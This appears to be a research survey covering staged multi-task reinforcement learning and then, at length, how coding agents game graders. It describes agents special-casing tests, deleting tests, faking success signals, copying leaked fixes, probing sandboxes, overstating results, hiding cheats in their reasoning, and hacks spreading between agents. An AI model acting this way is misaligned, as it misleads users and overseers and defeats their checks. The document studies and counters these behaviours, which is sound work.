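*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model trained in stages on different kinds of task. The first stage covered instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. The second mixed tool calling, science questions and output formats. After a step that restored lost abilities, the model trained on human preferences, long documents, contest programming and finally repository work. Instruction following came first because training on it lowered human preference scores, while training on preferences hardly affected instruction following. The developers write that the best order depends on the model, and they used a different order for this model's predecessor.

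*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a 550-billion-parameter model that also began with one mixed stage. Each update used 8,192 rollouts, from 512 prompts with 16 rollouts each. An even split across the fifteen or so areas in the mixture would give each area about 34 prompts, and the developers concluded that the signal for each area was too weak. They therefore trained more than ten specialist models, each with its own training procedure, and then merged them. The search specialist learned by imitating example searches, while hidden tests graded the software specialist. For the safety specialist, a fixed rule checked whether the agent had called the tool an attacker wanted it to call.

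The main model then wrote its own answers, and the specialist for each area scored every token:

A = log(specialist's probability) − log(model's probability)

If the specialist gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the model gives it 0.3, the advantage is 0.69. This *distillation* avoids unequal reward ranges because the advantage is in the same unit for every task, however that task's specialist was trained.

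| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | After the mixed stage | Final model | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 34.5 | 44.5 | 54.0 | 50.0 |
| GDPval (office work) | 23.2 | 28.9 | 46.7 | 49.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 63.5 | 65.8 | 71.7 | 72.5 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 14.3 | 31.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 19.7 | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 |

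Several specialist models were also trained on example solutions that were not used to train the main model, so the final column doesn't show that separate training beats mixed training.

Outside NVIDIA, *Maco-RL* (2026) reports training a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on repository repairs, command-line work and a third family of agent tasks, then adding feature development in a second stage. Each family had a set share of the rollouts. Within most families, the sampler split its budget 20/60/20 among three pools of tasks.

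Few of these choices rest on a published comparison.

| Choice | Support |
|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super: train on all environments together | stated: training on one at a time caused "severe regressions" elsewhere |
| Nemotron 3 Super: repository work in a separate stage | stated: slow rollouts |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2: instructions before preferences | stated: one harms the other, but not the reverse |
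| Nemotron 3 Ultra: a short warm-up on the specialists' data before distillation | tested: 46.7 against 35.3 on GDPval, 44.4 against 33.0 on BrowseComp, 26.7 against 26.3 on Humanity's Last Exam |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra: one rollout per prompt in distillation | tested, without figures: more rollouts brought no benefit |

The warm-up matters because a specialist can only give useful scores to answers of a kind it might have written itself.

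### Whether one task helps or harms another

A little calculus shows when training on one task affects another. Let g_A and g_B be the directions that most improve tasks A and B. A small step of size η along g_A changes the expected reward on B by about

η × (g_A · g_B)

The product is positive if the directions agree, negative if they conflict and zero if they are unrelated. For one step from the same model, each task affects the other equally. The one-way harm that NVIDIA saw between instructions and preferences must therefore build up over many steps, as each kind of training changes the model differently.

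Most reports on large mixed runs describe more help than harm. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) shows a range of benchmarks rising together in a single run of the family's smallest model. In Nemotron 3 Ultra, the mixed stage raised ten of eleven benchmarks, and the eleventh fell by 0.6 points, which is within the noise. One of Ultra's specialist models was trained by reinforcement learning only on subjects such as sociology, yet it also improved in mathematics and code. The final model beat the command-line specialist, especially on data-science tasks, and the developers suspect that training on office work helped there. *RISED* (2026) cites a comparison over five domains in which mixed training matched separately trained and merged models at a lower total cost.

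Training on one task after another gives less consistent results. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that later stages rarely damaged earlier skills and sometimes improved them. In Ramesh and colleagues' experiments, however, the model forgot earlier puzzles as it learned later ones, and the outcome depended on the order of the puzzles. The best sequential run reached 41.1% on its worst task, against 46.3% for their mixed method. The Nemotron-Cascade models were larger and had seen worked examples from every domain beforehand, which may have protected them.

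*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) isolates the effect of the order in which models train on different environments. It trains small models in six negotiation environments, including a calendar, a marketplace and a job interview, and changes only the order, keeping the starting point and procedure the same. An order chosen so that each stage would help the next did far better than one chosen to do the opposite. The latter also did much worse than a random order. Finding a good order takes extra work because it requires measuring how each environment affects the others.

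Some apparent conflict between tasks may come from the graders. *CARE-RL* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in stages and reached an average score of 48.3. Using a better judge for the open-ended tasks alone raised the average to 49.4, about as much as adjusting the updates to prevent interference with existing abilities, which alone raised it to 49.5. Using both raised it to 50.7.

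## How agents pass the checks without doing the task

A policy that trains on many kinds of task meets many graders, and a flaw in any one can let it earn full reward without doing the work. Earlier sections described self-praise that fooled judges, kernels written so that the timer missed their work, and loops that collect the same milestone reward twice. Agents also exploit weaknesses in test suites and other executable graders, in four main ways.

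| Kind of cheating | What the grader sees | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| Special-casing the visible tests | the right output for every test | wrong outputs for new inputs, or code that mentions particular test values |
| Altering or deleting tests | a suite without failures | test files that differ from the originals |
| Making the test run report success | a success signal | no correct result when a separate process calls the program |
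| Finding the reference answer | a correct solution | the agent's commands, or a patch almost identical to the official one |

**Special-casing.** A program that should double its input could pass the tests by storing a list of the test inputs and their answers. In ImpossibleBench, a set of programming problems, one test in each problem contradicts the task. A correct program fails that test, so a program that passes every test must have been fitted to the tests. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, ran four recent models on 100 such problems each, and the models cheated on 78% to 100% of them. Some of this may be confusion, since an agent could mistake the faulty test for the real specification.

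An agent can pass the tests by altering them. Comparing the test files before and after a rollout reveals any change. But some tasks require the agent to update tests, so a change alone doesn't prove that it cheated.

**False success reports.** *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues at Meta, 2026) examines three ways a program can fake success. It can end the test run early with a success signal, return an object that counts as equal to any expected answer, or change the test software's settings so that failures appear as passes. The study counts a program as a hack if it contains one of these tricks, passes the ordinary grader and fails a second check, in which a separate process calls the function directly and compares the results as text.

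**Retrieved answers** can produce a correct program, so no test can detect that the agent copied the fix instead of working it out. Copying may even be the best option for a user who wants a bug repaired. In training, however, rewarding it reinforces searching for fixes rather than writing them, and searching fails on new bugs that nobody has fixed yet.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways to catch cheating on programming problems: held-out tests, language-model judges and checks for edited test files. It found the judges highly effective in clear cases.

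### Looking up the answer

Benchmarks made from real bugs are vulnerable to this last kind of cheating because the fixes are already public. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit by the coding-tool company Cursor, which used a model to review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. In 57% of the runs, the agent found the fix on the web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it found the fix in later commits stored with the repository. The agent had retrieved the answer in 63% of the successful runs.

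When Cursor removed the history and restricted web access, Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. Opus 4.8 had earned about 55 of its 87 points with retrieved fixes but lost only 14, so it could probably have solved about three quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer.

Agents also search when there is nothing to find. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave nine models 20 tasks from Linux, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM, with three runs per task. The tasks came from a private collection and not from a public benchmark. The agents could read the code but not change it. Gui blocked the network and deleted every trace of later history, then recorded attempts to get at the answer at three levels of severity:

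1. looking for later versions of the code through ordinary version control or over the network;
2. reading the version-control system's internal storage for deleted changes;
3. searching the rest of the machine for a newer copy of the source or the hidden tests, or probing the sandbox itself.

Nearly every model looked for an existing fix. MiniMax M3.1 Flash did so on nine of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, while Kimi K2.7 Code did so on none, apart from one query about installed packages that Gui regards as ordinary engineering. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was in a benchmark, that such benchmarks often copy a whole repository, and that the fix might still be there. It then tried all three levels before starting the task.

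The study shows that the habit persists in a sealed environment, but it gives weaker evidence of how often. It pools the three runs of each task and counts attempts, none of which could succeed. It also puts listing the machine's installed libraries at the most severe level, although an honest engineer might do the same. Gui also reports that more models made attempts on harder tasks, with difficulty measured by the spread of rewards across repeated runs. That measure is imperfect because a task that models always fail has no spread, just like one they always pass.

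Claude Opus 4.8 made no attempt that Gui counts as cheating, and Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem. Jain's audit of the same model contradicts this. The two studies gave the model different software, instructions and permissions, and Jain notes that telling it to keep working without stopping made it try to cheat more often. Finding no cheating in one setup is therefore weak evidence that the model won't cheat in another.

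### Whether a warning helps

Roth and colleagues gave agents an opportunity to cheat and tracked whether they took it. They used the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, which ask an agent to do technical work by typing commands, and added a folder containing each task's reference solution and tests. Software recorded any access to those files, so no judge had to interpret the run to decide whether the agent had cheated. The researchers varied one instruction. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent opened the planted files.

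| Model | No warning | "Avoid unintended solutions" | Warning of an information leak | Solution and test files forbidden | Folder forbidden by name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

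The figures for runs without a warning probably overstate the cheating, because the note in the folder describes the files but doesn't forbid opening them. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the reference solution and offered to start again without it. The second column, which adds a general request not to cheat, is the most realistic, because a developer can make that request but can't name a weakness that nobody has discovered. The request roughly halved the rate for four of the five models. Gemini's rise from 47.7% to 59.8% could be chance, but the request clearly didn't reduce its cheating.

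Some agents found reasons why the instruction didn't apply to what they were doing. GLM-5.2, told not to read the folder's contents, reasoned that running the files was different from reading them. All the rates are lower bounds because the software detects only the planted shortcuts.

Agents cheated more on harder tasks here too, but they often started early. Half of the first accesses to the planted folder came in the first quarter of a run. Gui instead describes agents that try the task honestly first and search deleted history once they stall. The difference may be due to convenience, since the planted folder is easy to see while deleted history takes effort to find.

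### Overstated success in real work

Tests with planted shortcuts show what agents do when a shortcut is available, but ordinary work may offer shortcuts less often. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce. Some came from the public dataset SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own staff. A judge looked for overselling, in which the agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is, and monitor evasion, in which it weakens a review or check without permission.

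| Severe cases | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |

In one session, the agent had to convert a set of tests. It deleted one that kept failing, noted this in its reasoning, and then reported the tests as converted. In another, the agent used a broken tool to ask the user questions and got sixteen empty replies. It made up an answer to each question and saved the answers as the user's decisions.

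Transluce used Claude Opus 5 as the judge and had GPT-5.6 Sol argue against severe verdicts while the team refined the instructions. "Severe" means the behaviour was blatant or had serious consequences, so these figures exclude milder cases. The gap between the two columns is hard to explain because the users, projects and models all differed. Zhang also warns against comparing models, because each worked on a different selection of sessions.

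An overstated report can raise an agent's reward if the judge reads the agent's summary and believes it, as the judges of web sessions did. Training would then make the agent more likely to overstate its work.

### How cheating spreads between agents

When agents on a team read one another's code, a trick that one finds can spread to the others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this with problems from ImpossibleBench. The instructions forbade special-casing and let an agent stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. Most of the 17 experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna.

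Only 7% of these agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, each agent could open a file of its teammates' earlier programs. Software had labelled these programs "accepted" if they passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a cheating program labelled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The teammate's example explains only part of the rise from 7% to 94%. The team instructions also said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. That sentence alone led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat, while only 4 of 68 agents cheated in teams that saw neither the sentence nor any earlier work. In a cleaner comparison, the only change was one accepted cheat added to the file. With GPT-5.6 Luna, this raised the share of agents that cheated from 44% to 96%. GPT-4.1's share rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus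 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Vaid considers two explanations. The label may act as permission, or the example may simply supply a method that works. Evidence supports both. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents saw a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, so the label matters, but most agents still copied. In another experiment, a reviewing model rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the rejected code cheated anyway.

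A warning from an honest agent helped most before the cheat had been accepted. After the warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, while 82% copied an accepted one. The habit also carried over to a new problem in the same conversation, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they hadn't. When a fresh agent continued from written notes, the rates were closer, at 39% and 32%.

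In Vaid's experiments, nobody had trained the agents to cheat. Hu and colleagues started from two small open models that had learned in training to report success falsely, and showed those models' programs to other models as examples from a teammate. With ten examples from the more influential of the two, Claude Opus 4.7 produced confirmed hacks in 84.9% of its programs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.5%, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. But when GPT-5.5's first program failed and it could try again, it went on to produce at least one hack in 24.9% of cases.

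The hacking model could also pass the trick to another model through a plan. When it wrote only a plan in words and Llama 3.3 70B wrote the code, 16% of problems ended in a hack. This rose to 41% when both models could revise their work after a failure. Llama produced no hacks when the plan came from a model that didn't hack.

Whether the trick dies out or takes over depends on a simple ratio. Suppose each agent learns from k passing programs by earlier agents, and a small share x of those are hacks. The chance that an agent sees one hack is about kx. If it copies a single visible hack with probability θ and solves the task honestly with probability u, then the next round's share of hacks among passing programs is about

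x′ = (kθ / u) × x

With k = 5, θ = 0.1 and u = 0.8, the ratio is 0.63 and the hack fades. On harder tasks with u = 0.4, the ratio is 1.25 and the hack spreads, because there are too few honest solutions to dilute it. In one chain of Gemini agents on hard tasks, the share of hacks grew after the original cheater had left, and the comments justifying the hack became more persuasive.

These results matter for training wherever a policy's prompt includes earlier programs, such as those from a shared memory or a record of past attempts. If one of those programs passed a flawed grader by cheating, the prompt contains an example of cheating that is marked as successful.

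### Whether flawed training tasks teach the habit

GRPO rewards cheating most on the hardest tasks. If fifteen of the sixteen rollouts in a group fail without cheating and one passes by cheating, the one that cheated gets a large advantage, 3.87, just as a single legitimate success would. With partial credit, it gets the same advantage even if each of the other fifteen programs passes 80% of the tests. On an easy task where all sixteen pass, cheating gains nothing. Flawed training tasks should therefore produce agents that cheat mainly when a task is hard, which fits what Gui and Roth and colleagues observed.

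Developers have seen models learn to game benchmarks during training. Adams, Patankar and Martin report in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that a model in training at the company Poolside gained about 20% on SWE-Bench Pro over a weekend, reaching 64%. It had learned to extract the reference solution from repository history that should have been removed. Its scores on other benchmarks showed no such jump, and closing this loophole revealed further hacks.

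Controlled experiments show the same process. Hu and colleagues trained four open models for 500 steps on difficult contest problems with a grader that accepts false success reports. When the prompt described how to fool the grader, the reward rose while the share of programs that passed a separate grader stayed near zero. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, by Yudelson and Ivanov, describes an experiment in which Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B received no such description. Both models found hacks on their own in a varied set of coding tasks, and after training both also cheated more often in environments that were not used in training.

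Flawed tasks are common enough to be a plausible source of this problem. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit of 1,860 command-line tasks in which three strong models tried to pass the checks without doing the work. They succeeded on 409 tasks, or 22%.

But none of this shows where a particular commercial model learned this behavior. Gui's position is that the searches are "a learned shortcut" from training environments that leaked the answer, but Gui hasn't seen any model's training data. Different models use similar sequences of commands, which could come from similar flaws in training or from training text they have in common, since manuals explain version control in detail and people have published accounts of this exploit.

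Knowing the tricks seems to matter as well as reward. Hu and colleagues trained their two cheating models first on documents describing the tricks and then by reinforcement learning. Models that had only one stage passed almost nothing on to others. Vaid's results show that the immediate situation can matter as much as training, because one sentence about acceptance changed how often the same model cheated.

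A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with the leaks and one without, and then count how often each looks for the answer in a sealed environment.

### Whether cheating on tests leads to worse behaviour

A model that learns to cheat might also come to act badly in general. In a 2025 study by the AI company Anthropic, models that learned to cheat in the company's own coding environments also behaved badly in unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging work and cooperating with malicious users. Golechha, Black and Bloom set out to reproduce this study in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

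Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, trained four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. Some learned about the hacks from the prompt and others from about 70,000 synthetic documents. Most of the models learned to cheat reliably, but the effects on their wider behaviour were inconsistent. In the most affected run with documents alone, the overall misalignment score was 12.8%. Most of this came from one test, in which the model could frame a colleague and did so 65% of the time. On three other tests, it behaved badly 2.5% to 5.5% of the time. Even before any reinforcement learning, the documents had made two of the four models behave worse.

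Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no wider effect. Their trained models scored close to zero on Anthropic's tests, with one exception that was also present before training, and a broad search for differences found no significant change in GPT-OSS. Both models can become broadly misaligned, since supervised training on insecure code made them so. But reinforcement learning on hackable tasks seems to have taught them a set of tricks without changing their broader behavior. In unfamiliar environments, they often tried the first exploit they came up with and gave up if it failed.

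The documents may account for part of the difference. They present reward hacking as a single recognisable kind of behaviour, which a model may associate with bad characters, whereas a model that discovers tricks one at a time has no such label for them. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest this explanation, but no experiment has isolated it. They also used more varied environments than Golechha and colleagues, and the training methods differed. The evidence so far supports the view that reward hacking can lead to wider misbehaviour, but does not do so reliably.

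### Describing the shortcut differently in training

If the harm comes from what cheating means to the model, changing that meaning might prevent it. *Inoculation prompting* tells the model during training that the shortcut is acceptable. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains the idea as tying the bad behaviour to an unusual prompt, so that the behaviour doesn't appear under normal ones. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) gives an example of a prompt which says that the training run is meant to find weak environments and that reward hacking is therefore helpful.

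The clearest result comes from *Countdown-Code* (2026), which trained two Qwen models on arithmetic puzzles with a loophole in the test. When the training prompt included a sentence pointing to the loophole, both models cheated almost 100% of the time. The cheating almost disappeared when the researchers removed the sentence after training, so the models had learned to cheat in response to that cue. Removing the sentence therefore helps only if the cue never appears in ordinary work, and a user who mentions how the tests work might supply it by accident.

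Golechha and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they trained Olmo-7B six times, each with a different prompt, ranging from a request to cheat to a prohibition. The model learned to cheat every time, fastest when asked to and slowest when told not to. Inoculation prompts led to the highest rates of framing a colleague and disrupting a monitor, though the method is meant to reduce such behavior. With one run per prompt, this could be chance. *Shallow Beliefs* reports that trying to change the meaning of cheating through synthetic documents instead of the prompt didn't protect the model from wider misalignment.

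Banning the shortcut in the training prompt doesn't work for long. Hu and colleagues found that a ban delayed and reduced cheating but didn't prevent it, and that the models often hid or disguised the cheating in their reasoning. Yudelson and Ivanov added a strongly worded ban halfway through training. Cheating fell briefly and then recovered, and the models never mentioned the ban. Explicit bans did succeed in Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench, but the models there weren't being trained. During training, the reward continues to reinforce cheating despite the ban.

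### Closing the gaps in the grader

**Hidden tests** catch special-casing if their inputs differ from the visible ones. Hu and colleagues' separate grader blocked all three kinds of false success report, but it reused the visible test cases, so some Qwen programs still passed with hard-coded answers. Hidden tests also can't detect a copied solution.

**Graders outside the agent's reach** prevent the agent from changing the tests or the test software. The grader can copy the agent's files into a clean environment, restore the original tests and run them there. Partial measures tend to fail. Yudelson and Ivanov varied how their tasks ran the tests so that no single trick would work everywhere, but both models still found one. They replaced the programs that run the test commands with dummies that always report success. Kimi also got around a filter for forbidden code by assembling the forbidden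 word from two halves.

**Removing the history** blocks the most productive route to the reference answer. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes hiding the original history until grading and blocking five GitHub addresses, but says these fixes may not be complete. Cursor is stricter, blocking the whole network by default except for sites that supply software packages. This is useful because one of the agents in Jain's audit found the hidden tests on a copy of the benchmark elsewhere on the web. But both measures remove tools that an engineer would use honestly, so training in sealed environments may leave a policy worse at using project history. Gui's results also show that models trained elsewhere keep searching for the answer even after it has been removed.

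**Auditing tasks before use** finds weaknesses while they can still be repaired. In the audit of 1,860 tasks, a judge separated hacks from honest solutions among the runs that passed. The researchers manually checked the first 49 environments it flagged and found no false alarms. The other 78% of tasks aren't necessarily safe, since a stronger model may find exploits that these three models missed. Poolside's experience suggests repeating the audit on the policy's own rollouts during training, especially after a sudden jump in score on a single benchmark.

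**Code review** can catch hacks that pass the tests. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, asking a coder to check its own work reduced hacks for every model, but most still produced some. A separate reviewing model blocked most hacks. Several reviewers let through almost none, but even those rejected some correct solutions. Most reviewers accepted more hacks when they could see that the program had passed its tests, so it is better to hide the test results from them.

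### Punishing detected cheating

The reward can also use a detector's output, and the share of cheats the detector must catch depends on the penalty. Suppose passing the tests earns 1, honest work on a hard task succeeds 5% of the time, cheating always passes, and the detector catches a share d of the cheats. If a caught cheat earns 0, cheating earns 1 − d on average, so the detector has to catch more than 95% of cheats for honest work to earn more. If a caught cheat earns −1, cheating earns 1 − 2d on average, and the detector only has to catch more than 47.5%. However, the larger penalty also takes more reward away from honest rollouts that the detector flags by mistake.

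This calculation assumes that all cheats are equally easy to catch. If the detector catches 90% of one kind and 10% of another, the first earns an average reward of −0.8 and the second +0.8. Training then replaces the cheat that is usually caught with the one that is usually missed, and the number of alarms falls just as it would if the agent had stopped cheating.

Vaid cites work by Baker and colleagues (2025), who used a monitor that read a model's reasoning to detect cheating. The monitor worked well until they added it to the reward. Under strong optimization, the agents then kept cheating but stopped revealing their intent in their reasoning. Vaid also cites a 2026 study by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues in which penalizing only the final actions also led to concealment, which carried over to new tasks.

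Models can hide a hack in their reasoning even when no one penalizes that reasoning. In the runs by Hu and colleagues with documents and an ordinary prompt, the Qwen models left out or disguised their hacks in about 30% of the accompanying reasoning, and Llama and Gemma did so in close to 100%. Golechha and colleagues saw more of this when they penalized the model for drifting from its starting point. The model then described an honest solution in its reasoning but wrote a program that cheated.

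Using a detector to find and repair flawed tasks is therefore safer than using it to penalize the agent. A developer who does penalize detected cheating can keep a second detector out of the reward and base it on different evidence, such as file access or hidden tests. If the first detector's alarms fall and the second's do not, the policy is still cheating and has learned to avoid detection by the first.
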